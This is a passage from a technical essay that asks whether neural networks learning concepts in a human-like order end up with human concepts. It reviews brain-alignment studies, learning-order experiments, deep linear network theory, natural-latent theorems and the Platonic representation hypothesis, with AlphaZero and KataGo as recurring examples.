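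This conflicts less with the Pythia results than it seems. Yang and colleagues divided training into stages by how much the network's performance had improved, so their "late" stage ends when the network has more or less mastered the grammar. Pythia's match with the language network also rose while it was learning grammar, then levelled off. The tiny networks had nothing further to learn, so we can't use them to test whether likeness lasts once a network goes beyond the human task. The weaker match between late changes and sensory areas means only that later learning was about something else, not that the network lost anything.

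### Vision: one long run and many finished networks

The clearest case of likeness that rises and stays comes from vision. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv3, a network with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.7 billion unlabeled images. They compared its checkpoints with brain scans of eight people looking at photographs and with magnetic recordings of four others, which show the timing of brain activity more precisely. The average correlation between activity in the scans and activity predicted from the network rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 at the end, and was 0.45 at the best location. The correlation reached half its final value after about 2% of training.

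The match appeared first in the areas that process simple features such as edges, and last in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Across 15 areas, the time needed to reach half the final match correlated at 0.91 with distance from the first visual area. The areas where the match appeared last were also those that grow most between infancy and adulthood. All the recordings came from adults, so the study doesn't show that children's brains acquire these representations in this order, even though it looks like a human learning order.

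Raugel and colleagues also trained separate networks to find out what produces the match. The final score rose slightly with network size, from 0.096 for the smallest network to 0.107 for the largest. Networks trained on everyday photographs matched the brain better than those trained on the same number of satellite or microscope images.

Comparisons of many finished networks are less encouraging. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks against recordings from the inferotemporal cortex, an area that helps primates recognise objects. The more accurately the networks labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard test, the worse they predicted the neurons' activity. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted this activity no better than another with 74.3%. The recordings came from fewer than 100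 neurons in two monkeys, which each saw only 14 images, but the same trend appeared in three other datasets.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. It reports that the match with monkey neurons improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, then declined. At the peak, networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. A 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet matched the neurons only as well as a much weaker one from 2019.

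Added knowledge is a poor explanation for this fall, because here too the researchers predicted brain activity from the network's features and could ignore any extra ones. The accurate networks seem to rely on different features from the ones primates use. Linsley and colleagues asked people to mark the parts of an image that helped them recognise an object. The most accurate networks agreed with people less than moderately accurate ones did, and often relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

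But these networks may not have lost any human-like features during training. The comparison is between finished networks with different designs and training data, and the newer ones may never have had those features. This may be why the results differ from those for DINOv3, although the two studies also used different species and brain areas. Testing checkpoints from one of the highly accurate networks would show whether its match with the neurons peaked and then fell.

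Something in the usual training, rather than high accuracy itself, seems to cause the decline in networks' likeness to primate vision. Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to label images while also giving weight to the parts that people had marked as important. These networks predicted the monkey neurons better than any of the others, without becoming less accurate.

By contrast, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 young children. The network saw one frame and a tenth of a slightly later one, and learned to fill in the rest of the later frame. As training continued, its match with early visual areas rose quickly and its match with higher areas rose more gradually, in both human brain scans and monkey recordings. Learning from children's video instead of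 more varied video reduced the peak match with higher areas by only about 2%.

The network's skills also appeared in stages. It had made 80% of its eventual progress at judging depth after 4.6% of training, at predicting simple physical events after 8.7%, at tracking motion after 17.4% and at picking out whole objects only after 69.8%. Aw and colleagues warn against reading much into this order, because it partly reflects how hard each test was and how they scored it, and nobody has given children matching tests. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that even when checkpoints resemble stages of child development, the resemblance is only a correlation until someone changes the training and sees whether the sequence changes as predicted.

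Aw and colleagues made one such change, although they looked at its effect on final abilities. They trained one version on 132 hours of video from a single child, in order of the child's age, and it performed about as well as a version trained on the same video in random order.

### What carries over to agents trained by reinforcement

Nearly all of these networks learned by predicting text or images, or from labels that people provided. The exception is a control network in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, which learned to judge whether sentences in the miniature language were grammatical only from a reward for its answers. Its best accuracy averaged 96% over ten training runs, compared with 79% for the human learners at their best, but its representations did not significantly match the learners' brain activity. A network that learned the same judgments from the correct answers did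 match, though the location of the match varied a lot from run to run.

An agent can therefore master a human task without any detectable likeness to how people represent it. But this result is a weak basis for predictions about AlphaZero, because the network tested was tiny and the lack of a significant match doesn't prove there was none. AlphaZero also gets much richer feedback than a reward for each answer. Its search gives the policy a target probability for every move, which is closer to learning from correct answers.

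The timing of the peak in how well networks predict human reading times doesn't apply to self-play either, because those networks trained on a fixed collection of human writing, whereas the games in self-play change as the agent improves. Part of the reason for the later fall is also specific to language. A network can memorise facts from text that most people don't know, such as Elvis's birthplace, and chess has no equivalent of these.

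An agent may play less like people as it trains and still keep their concepts. AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves less often than a network trained on human games did, but this alone can't show whether it lacked human concepts or had added better ones. To find out, researchers could remove a human concept from an agent's activations at every checkpoint and measure how much worse it plays, while also tracking how often the intact agent picks strong human players' moves. If it matched human moves less often over time but removing the concept hurt its play as much as before, the agent would probably have kept the concept and learned something more.

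## Why can two learners share an order and end with different concepts?

Two learners can pick up ideas in the same order simply because they are learning about the same thing. In chess, having extra material goes with winning in most kinds of position, differences in material come up in almost every game, and a learner can measure them just by counting. Any learner that improves gradually will therefore probably pick up on material early. Whether a black pawn stood on h6 or h7 decided if AlphaZero's queen sacrifice worked, but that detail matters in far fewer positions and only in combination with other things, so a learner will pick it up late, if at all.

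On this view, people and machines learn in a similar order because they are learning the same game. The order mostly reflects how strong, frequent and simple each regularity is. The final concepts also depend on the learner's data, training objective, network capacity and training time. A child and AlphaZero meet the same strong regularities but differ in nearly everything else, so they can learn in a similar order and still end with different concepts.

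If $C$ stands for all of these causes together, the common-cause explanation amounts to

$$P(\text{final concepts} \mid \text{order}, C) = P(\text{final concepts} \mid C)$$

Someone who knew $C$ would learn nothing more about the final concepts from the learning order. Nobody knows $C$ for chess, so the order is still useful indirect evidence about it. But it is mainly evidence about the strongest regularities, which two good learners were likely to share anyway. The order therefore gives some support to retention, since training on the data will keep reinforcing those concepts, but very little to exclusivity.

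### A network whose learning order can be calculated

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the learning order of a deep linear network. Each output of such a network is a weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. The simplest version has one hidden layer.

The correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data break up into separate patterns, each with a strength $s$ (a singular value of the correlation matrix). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli returned to the model in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), with an example in which the network has to predict the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One pattern separates the animals, which can move, from the plants, which can't. It is stronger than the patterns that separate the canary from the salmon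 and the oak from the rose, because it accounts for more of the data.

The network carries each pattern through two weights, $a$ into the hidden layer and $b$ out of it. Their product, $u = ab$, is how strongly the network currently expresses the pattern, and training should bring it up to $s$. Training adjusts both weights in the direction that reduces the squared error $(s - ab)^2$:

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

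The constant $\tau$ sets the time scale, and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Because each weight's growth is proportional to the other weight, neither grows much while both are tiny. If the two start out equal, the equations combine into

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u)$$

so a pattern grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears full strength. Solving for the time it takes to get from a small starting value $u_0$ to half of $s$ gives

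$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s - u_0}{u_0}$$

The logarithm changes little from one pattern to the next, so doubling a pattern's strength roughly halves the time. With four patterns that all start at $u_0 = 0.001$, the results are:

| Strength $s$ | Time to reach half strength | Share learned at $3\tau$ | Time to half strength with no hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46τ | 100% | 0.69τ |
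| 5 | 0.85τ | 100% | 0.69τ |
| 2 | 1.9τ | 99% | 0.69τ |
| 0.5 | 6.2τ | 4% | 0.69τ |

Suppose two learners' data share the three strong patterns, but each learner's data also contain a different weak pattern of strength 0.5. At $3\tau$, each learner expresses its weak pattern at a strength of about 0.02, compared with 10 for the strongest shared pattern, so the two look almost identical. By $12\tau$, each has learned more than 99% of its weak pattern, and they give different answers wherever those patterns matter. They were heading for different endpoints from the start, but the difference was too weak to measure early on.

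Two learners with different capacities can end with different concepts even when they train on the same data. Saxe and colleagues show that a network with fewer hidden units than there are patterns learns only the strongest patterns, one for each unit. With three hidden units, a network would learn patterns in the order shown in the table but would never learn the pattern of strength 0.5, however long it trained.

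Two learners can also reach the same endpoint without sharing an order, as people and AlphaGo Zero apparently did with ladders in Go. In the last column of the table, a network with no hidden layer learns all four patterns at about the same time and ends with exactly the same mapping from inputs to outputs as the deep network.

The model also reproduces some of the ways children learn. When the data form a hierarchy, the network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species. Psychologists have long argued that children's concepts also develop from broad to fine. Some of the mistakes are similar too. Children sometimes say that worms have bones, and for part of its training the network predicts, to some degree, that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet what separates a canary from a salmon. Further training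 on the same data removes this childlike error. The relative strengths of the patterns in the data are enough to explain the resemblance.

### What the linear model leaves out

The formula assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, that the weights start small and balanced, and that the patterns don't interfere with one another. It can still be accurate when these assumptions don't hold exactly. When Saxe and colleagues simulated linear networks starting from small random weights, the learning curves stayed close to the formula, as did those of a nonlinear network on the same task. They caution that the match with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

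Linearity itself is a bigger limitation. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends the theory towards nonlinear networks, notes that deep linear networks can represent only linear mappings. Much of chess isn't linear. A pinned knight may be harmless or fatal depending on where several other pieces stand, and no weighted sum of piece positions captures that. The linear model also can't explain how simplicity affects learning order, because every pattern in it is an equally simple weighted sum and only strength decides which is learned first. A real network can learn a strong but complicated pattern after a weak but simple one.

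The model's data also stay fixed, while an agent in self-play changes its data as it learns. Once both copies of the agent stop giving pieces away, material is level in more of their games, and other factors must decide the result. King safety may become a strong predictor of the result only then. If so, the agent learns material first partly because learning it leads to games in which king safety predicts the result.

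### How far the task sets the order

*Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) tested whether different networks learn in the same order. The researchers trained many networks on ImageNet photographs and scored each photograph by how early and how reliably the networks labeled it correctly. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, a different design, and still 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much weaker one.

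As a group, however, the AlexNet networks stopped improving at about 60% accuracy and the ResNet-50 networks at about 80%. ResNet-50 first learned the photographs that AlexNet learned, then went on to others. On a smaller set of animal photographs, even a linear network started with roughly the same images as its nonlinear counterpart, then stopped at 43% accuracy while the nonlinear one reached 56%. In both comparisons, watching the weaker network would have been a good way to predict only what the stronger one learned first.

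The shared order depends on structure in the data. When Hacohen and colleagues gave images random labels, the networks memorised all of them, but each in its own order. The common order also disappeared on artificial images of striped patches, although the networks reached similar accuracy. The order also depends on the learner. AdaBoost, a method that adds up many simple classifiers, learned a set of small photographs in an order that correlated only 0.35 with the networks' order. So neural networks may agree partly because they are all neural networks, and their agreement doesn't guarantee that people would follow the same order. The study also ranks images rather than concepts, and two networks can learn to label the same photograph correctly at the same time for different reasons.

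A robot that learns to count allows a closer comparison with people. Children typically understand "one" first, then "two", then "three", before they grasp that counting works for any number. Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, trained a network on recordings from a robot arm that moved a camera over as many as ten balls, one at a time. The network had to give the count and predict the arm's next position. It learned small numbers first whether the researchers presented the examples from 1 to 10, from 10 to 1 or in random order. With a tenth of the training data, final accuracy differed modestly, at 85.7%, 84.0% and 90.1% respectively.

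This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers changed the order only within each pass through the data, so the network still met every number in every pass. Small numbers were also more common in the data, and counting to seven involves counting to six first. Causes like these would give children and networks the same order without any deeper similarity between them. In another test, the researchers shuffled the arm positions among the examples so that they no longer matched the pictures, and the learning curve barely changed. The network's childlike progress therefore didn't depend on connecting the pictures with the arm's movements, which is one of the ways pointing is thought to help children.

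The type of learner also affected the result here. Networks trained on the pictures without the arm positions made rough guesses across the whole range of numbers from early on, instead of mastering one number at a time. Shangguan and colleagues liken this to the approximate sense of quantity that people share with many animals.

### What early learning leaves behind

Several experiments suggest that changing the learning order while keeping everything else the same changes the final network somewhat, which wouldn't happen if order were only a symptom of its causes.

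In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated features of a string of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether four other digits contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later, but finished with perfect accuracy on both. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in a late layer's activations each feature explained. The easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one about 5%, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

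To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had mastered it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, which spread it over more directions. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant digits and also taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. One exception to the general tendency is an experiment in which ResNet image networks devoted the largest share of their representation to shape, the feature they learned most slowly.

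If this holds for AlphaZero, early concepts such as material may take up a large part of its final representations partly because it learned them early. That could make them easier to find, but it wouldn't mean they have more influence on which move AlphaZero chooses. In the experiments, both features mattered equally to the network's output, whatever share of the activations each took up.

This also makes it harder to judge how similar two finished learners are. Lampinen and colleagues compared a network that computed both the easy and the hard feature with networks that computed only one. By a standard measure, the two-feature network's representations looked very similar to those of the easy-feature network and very different from those of the hard-feature network. They suggest that such biases may help explain why quite different designs match brain recordings about equally well, because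 the simplest features dominate the comparison and every network learns those. The linear example has the same problem. A pattern's contribution to the variation in a network's outputs grows with the square of the pattern's strength, so the three patterns that the two learners share account for 99.8% of the variation even after both have fully learned their different weak patterns.

The effects of learning order can persist through a long period of identical training. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks that began with the same weights. One network in each pair learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits for 50,000 updates, with the same images in the same sequence. Their final accuracy differed by only 0.18 percentage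 points on average. However, their representations differed by 0.19 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match, and this difference had not shrunk since the 10,000th update.

The two networks seem to have differed mostly in the form of their knowledge. After 10,000 updates, simple classifiers trained on their activations recognised digits about equally well, provided they had 500 labelled examples of each digit. Small networks can also end up different because of chance variation in training unrelated to the order of concepts, so a score of 0.19 is hard to interpret on its own. The long run covered only five pairs.

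### People and networks under the same curriculum

The experiment most relevant to human-like order varied the order of training examples for both people and networks. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs came in eight kinds, which differed in wings, body pattern and antennae. A rule about one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds, and the other two were exceptions. Some people saw the exceptions mostly late in training, some mostly early and some at a constant rate, but everyone saw each kind equally often overall. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's sequence of 240 trials.

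In the group with a constant mix, people and networks had the same task and tended to learn the rule first, but individual learners ended with different concepts. At the final test, 44% of these people had learned the rule and its exceptions, 30% were still using the rule alone, and the rest were guessing or following something else. The networks split in much the same way, with 41% learning the rule and its exceptions and 40% still using the rule alone.

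Changing the order changed how many did:

| When the exceptions came | People who learned rule and exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant mix | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Mostly early | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Some of this is ordinary forgetting, since people who met the exceptions early had not seen one for a while when they were tested. To check, Rubruck and colleagues gave every network 48 more trials with the same mix. The harm from meeting exceptions early vanished, and the benefit of meeting them late shrank from about 6 percentage points of accuracy on exceptions to 4. They ran this check only on networks, so it's unclear how much of the larger effect in people would last.

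The researchers think that learning a simple rule makes learners lose information they later need. In the networks, the representations of the eight bugs at first lay almost along a single line, which corresponded to the rule. Seeing the exceptions late helped move them off that line. A second experiment, with 1,027 people, supports this account. Before the main task, some people learned to sort a different set of bugs by a one-feature rule, and others by a rule that combined two features. Seeing the exceptions late raised the share who learned both the rule and the exceptions from 42% to 79% in the one-feature group, but only from 51% to 73% in the two-feature group. Networks differed similarly in how accurately they sorted the exceptions, but the difference disappeared when the researchers prevented the hidden layer from changing. Earlier learning can therefore affect how much the order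 of later lessons matters.

These results are some of the best evidence that learning order predicts human-like concepts. The networks' mix of strategies was closer to that of people with the same curriculum than if the researchers had matched networks to curricula at random. Changing the order moved people and networks in the same direction. However, the researchers chose the networks' learning rate and noise to fit the human accuracy curves, and the task has only eight items, so a network can't discover anything in it that people don't know.

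### What path dependence would add to the prediction

If training is path-dependent, concepts learned early help determine which ones come later, so the order gives a forecaster information beyond the task, the network and the length of training. An agent that started with human concepts might then be more likely to build further human-like concepts on top of them. Without path dependence, a forecaster who knew the task, the network and the length of training could ignore the order.

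In self-play, this effect can also arise because an agent's early concepts influence the games it later trains on. A mistaken early concept can therefore go uncorrected, as Tseng and colleagues suspect happened with KataGo's blind spot for ring-shaped groups.

Some direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes an agent that learned four parking tasks one after another. It seemed to reuse the representations from its first task for all the others, and an experiment with the reverse order suggested that whichever task came first biased later learning. But the training method, unlike ordinary self-play, protected weights that had mattered for earlier tasks, so some of this persistence was there by design.

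Strong path dependence could also make learning order a worse predictor of human-like final concepts. If the final network depends on every detail of its training, it depends on details that the published learning order leaves out, such as the random starting weights and the particular games played. The AlphaZero runs that settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez are a small example. A human-like order is most informative if the final network depends on the broad sequence of concepts and not much on these details.

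*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) gives an artificial example of that combination. Networks learned arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 9,973, like hours on a clock, and only the order of the examples varied. With two fixed orders, networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new problems after training on 0.3% of the possible ones, while networks given an order designed to obstruct them learned nothing useful. The successful networks represented numbers as waves, and the order determined the main frequency of those waves whatever the starting weights. So order can determine both whether a network finds a general solution and what form that solution takes. But these sequences were carefully constructed, unlike the changing stream of games in self-play, and the experiment didn't test whether learning one concept before another has the same effect.

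### Predicting from an order and changing it

A learning order can be a good predictor without being useful for training. Hacohen and colleagues found an order that predicts very well which photographs a new network will learn first. When they used it as a curriculum, with the easier photographs first, it didn't seem to help the networks learn. The order reliably indicated which photographs were easy, but the networks were already learning those first.

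Learners also may not learn things in the order they are taught. The counting network learned small numbers first even when each pass through the data began with 10. Lampinen and colleagues got a network to learn the hard feature first, but only by withholding the easy feature until the network had mastered the hard one. A chess program given lessons on king safety before its first game might still start to value material first, and an experimenter who didn't check for this could wrongly conclude that learning order has no effect.

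A proper test in chess would train one group of networks to judge material before king safety and another in the reverse order, with the same total training on each concept. Researchers would use probes to confirm that the groups had learned in different orders, then train both through the same long period of self-play. They would check whether the final concepts, including any that people lack, differed more between the groups than within them. If they did not, the order of these two concepts would still be a sign of what the game rewards early on, but imposing the human order would not make the final concepts more human.

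## Do natural-abstraction arguments imply that an agent's final concepts will be human ones?

If learning order mostly reflects which patterns in a game are strongest and simplest, those patterns might lead every good learner to the same final concepts. People and AlphaGo Zero learned about ladders at very different stages, yet the rules of Go seem to have led both to the same idea. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes a similar claim more generally. It gives some reason to expect a capable agent to keep many human concepts, but even if it is true, the agent can also have concepts that no person has.

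### What the hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, built the hypothesis on the fact that short summaries of complicated things often work very well. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, it is enough to know how the gear is turning. The hypothesis has three parts, any of which could be false while the others are true:

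- The world abstracts well, meaning that for most systems a short summary contains nearly everything that matters for predicting distant parts of the world.
- Many different kinds of learner find roughly the same summaries, which are the natural abstractions.
- The concepts that people ordinarily use are among them.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) divides these claims further and points out that people needn't use every natural abstraction. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but can learn the concept from a few examples. On this version of the hypothesis, general-purpose learners such as people can learn any natural abstraction once they come across it, unless it is too complex for them.

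The natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore be true even if AlphaZero has a concept that no grandmaster has. It predicts that people can learn an agent's extra concepts, not that the agent will have only human ones. Consistent with this prediction, grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves, and Go professionals absorbed new ideas from programs within a few years.

### When one agent's concept must appear in another's

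*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes part of the hypothesis precise. A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations, such as the bias of a coin. In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew his could work out hers.

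Alice's latent variable, $\Lambda$, has to meet two conditions. The first is that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common. For someone who knows $\Lambda$, the parts are independent:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is that either part is enough to recover $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing $X_1$. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in two distant regions of a container, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the motion of the molecules in one region by observing their motion in the other.

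Coin flips show how the conditions work. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and Alice, who doesn't know this, records 1,000 flips and splits the record into halves. If the first half contains 306 heads, she should expect about 306 in the second. If she had known the bias, she would have expected 300 whatever happened in the first half, so the bias makes the halves independent. Each half also reveals the bias fairly well. The typical error of an estimate from 500 flips is

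$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

so both halves will probably give an answer close to 0.6. The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent.

Bob may instead think about the size and position of a lead weight inside the coin. Under the theorem, his latent variable must determine Alice's if it also makes the halves independent. Anyone who knew enough about the weight could calculate the bias. But the bias doesn't determine the weight's size and position, because many combinations of the two produce the same bias. Bob's latent variable can contain any amount of information that Alice's lacks.

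The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Alice can calculate her latent variable from either half, and the two results always agree. Given Bob's latent variable, the halves are independent, so the two results are too. But two independent quantities can't always agree if either varies. Alice's latent variable can therefore have only one value once Bob's is fixed, which means that his determines hers.

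Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the entire first half of the record, $X_1$, as his latent variable, since someone who already knows $X_1$ can learn nothing more from it about $X_2$. Alice's latent variable is then a function of Bob's only if she can recover it from $X_1$. The same argument applies to the second half, $X_2$.

In realistic cases, the conditions hold only approximately. If the two parts of the data are within $\epsilon_1$ bits of being independent given Bob's latent variable, and either part alone leaves at most $\epsilon_2$ bits of uncertainty about Alice's, then Bob's variable determines Alice's to within $\epsilon_1 + 2\epsilon_2$ bits. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 coin flips, where every bias is equally likely beforehand, and ask whether heads or tails was more common in the first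 batch. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, compared with 1 bit for a blind guess. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

### An agent that predicts better than people

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, but a superhuman agent is interesting because it predicts better than humans do. AlphaZero disagrees with grandmasters about who is winning and which moves are good, so the theorem can't apply to everything AlphaZero and grandmasters know about chess.

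The argument can still apply to parts of an agent's model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents need to agree only about the chosen $X_1$ and $X_2$. They compare this to a change of scientific theory. Where the old theory made correct predictions, a new one that explains the same observations must determine the old theory's natural latents, even if it uses very different terms.

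A small change to the coin example shows what a better predictor might add. Suppose two coins take turns, one landing heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. A person who counts only total heads will think there is one fair coin, while a program that tracks the order will detect both coins. Their forecasts of the total in each half are almost identical, about 250 heads give or take 11. But for the next flip, the person predicts a 50% chance of heads, while the program predicts 60% or 40%, depending on which coin is next.

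The person's single bias is the average of the program's two, so the program can still compute the human concept. But the program also represents the difference between the two biases, which is 0.2. Either half of the record is enough to estimate this difference to within about 0.04, so it is also an approximate natural latent, and the person has no concept of it. The person would probably understand it at once if someone pointed out the alternation.

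The theorem gives conditional support for the claim that an agent's final concepts will retain human ones, but no support for the claim that they will all be human ones. It could also apply to two checkpoints of one agent, with an early one as Alice and the final one as Bob. The final network's latent variables would then have to determine any natural latents the early network had found where its predictions were already right, but there is no such guarantee where training corrected those predictions. The theorem also leaves little room for approximate agreement, because it assumes that the agents' predictions match exactly, and the paper's error terms cover only the conditions on the latent variables.

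This is hard to apply to chess because someone has to choose the two parts. They could be the positions at move 20 and move 30 of the same game. Material can often be recovered from each, since many games have quiet stretches without captures, but knowing it doesn't make the two positions independent. If the centre is full of blocked pawns at move 20, it is probably still blocked at move 30, whatever the material. Adding the pawn structure to the latent variable would help, but then the kings' positions would have to be added too, and so on. A latent variable that explained every connection would contain much of the position at move 20, and most of that can't be recovered from the position at move 30.

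Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents don't always exist. Their examples of systems that have them are a gas, a die and a random process in which some features last much longer than others. The last is the closest to chess, but nobody appears to have shown that king safety or any other strategic concept is a natural latent in chess. Whether a natural latent exists can also depend on how the system is divided into parts. Chan and colleagues give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so each particle's position reveals which side the other is on. Describing the same system by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them can remove this shared information.

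Even where natural latents exist, Bob's latent variable can determine Alice's without Bob having Alice's concept. A chess position determines whether the king is safe, but a beginner looking at the board may not be able to tell. Chan and colleagues illustrate the general point with cryptography, where a scrambled message can contain all the information in the original and still be useless to anyone who can't unscramble it. They also note that the mathematics describes all the shared information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts. An agent that tracked a gear's speed and temperature would have the same information as one that tracked their sum and difference. The theorem is therefore of little help in assessing weighting, the claim that an agent combines its concepts as people do.

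Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why different minds converge, though they say explaining this was not the main aim of their paper. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are connected, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the largest summary that can be recovered from every part, so it suits a learner that can't rely on any single input. Both are plausible reasons for a network to find natural latents, but neither proves that training will produce them.

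### Does AlphaZero support the hypothesis?

AlphaZero looks like good evidence for natural abstractions because it learned many human chess concepts without any human games to copy. Chan and colleagues cite these concepts as evidence for the hypothesis.

The human concepts found in AlphaZero support the claim that people and machines share some abstractions. But probes for human concepts can't show how many other concepts AlphaZero has, and Schut and colleagues found ideas in it that surprised grandmasters.

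Chess may also be an unusual test. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes everyday concepts, such as dogs and chairs, from specialised ones that people invent for a purpose, such as chess. It argues that there is less reason to expect different minds to converge on the specialised kind. This argument is more convincing for inventing chess than for learning to play it, because AlphaZero is given the board, pieces and rules, and these strongly constrain which strategic ideas are useful.

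KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The rule that a group without liberties dies is short and applies to every shape, so if Go has any natural abstractions, this should be one. Rings were rare in self-play, so KataGo might at first have lacked examples, like a person who has never seen snow. But a person learns what snow is after a few snowfalls, while KataGo's blind spot remained after long training on ring positions. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that it concerns general-purpose learners and KataGo only plays Go, but that reply would also weaken AlphaZero's successes as evidence for the hypothesis.

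AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, says the available data from people, animals and AI systems are consistent with the hypothesis, but that none come from systems that are superhuman across the board. It also says the theory is too undeveloped to predict what such systems would learn. In 2023, Chan and colleagues found no theorem showing that different learners acquire the same abstractions. They also found few experiments, even though Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly empirical. The 2025 theorem fills part of the gap by specifying when translation is possible, but it assumes that the agents have already learned their models.

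### Convergence among machines

A related idea has been tested more often. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, since the paper treats images and text as different shadows of the same world.

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues give both the same $n$ items and find each item's $k$ nearest neighbours in each network's representations. The score is the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

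$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in networks A and B. Among 78 vision networks, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations. In another test, vision networks received pictures from Wikipedia and language models received the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

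The highest of these scores was only about 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, that would mean sharing one or two of them. The score is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for a thousand items, but Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, larger networks can get closer to the best solution, and networks tend to favour simple solutions. They also describe an idealised world in which certain learners must converge. These learners represent two observations as similar when they occur together more often than chance would predict:

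$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + \text{constant}$$

If pictures and text both record every event without losing information, these probabilities are the same for both, so a learner that sees only pictures ends up with the same similarities as one that sees only text.

AlphaZero fits this argument badly. It has the same information about a position as a human player, since both can see the whole board, but they learn from different games and therefore from different probabilities. Huh and colleagues also say their argument holds only for systems that must do many tasks well, since a specialized system may find shortcuts that are "detached from reality".

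*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) gives some experimental support for that limitation. Networks trained on two tasks had more similar representations than networks trained on one, even when the compared networks had no task in common. The single-task networks performed about as well, so high performance alone did not make their representations similar. This is a reason for caution in applying natural-abstraction arguments to AlphaZero, which trains on one game at a time.

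### What the newer tests found

Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity scores rise with network size, even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers have more numbers that can match by chance. Researchers also often report only the best-matching pair of layers, and deeper networks give them more pairs to choose from. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs.

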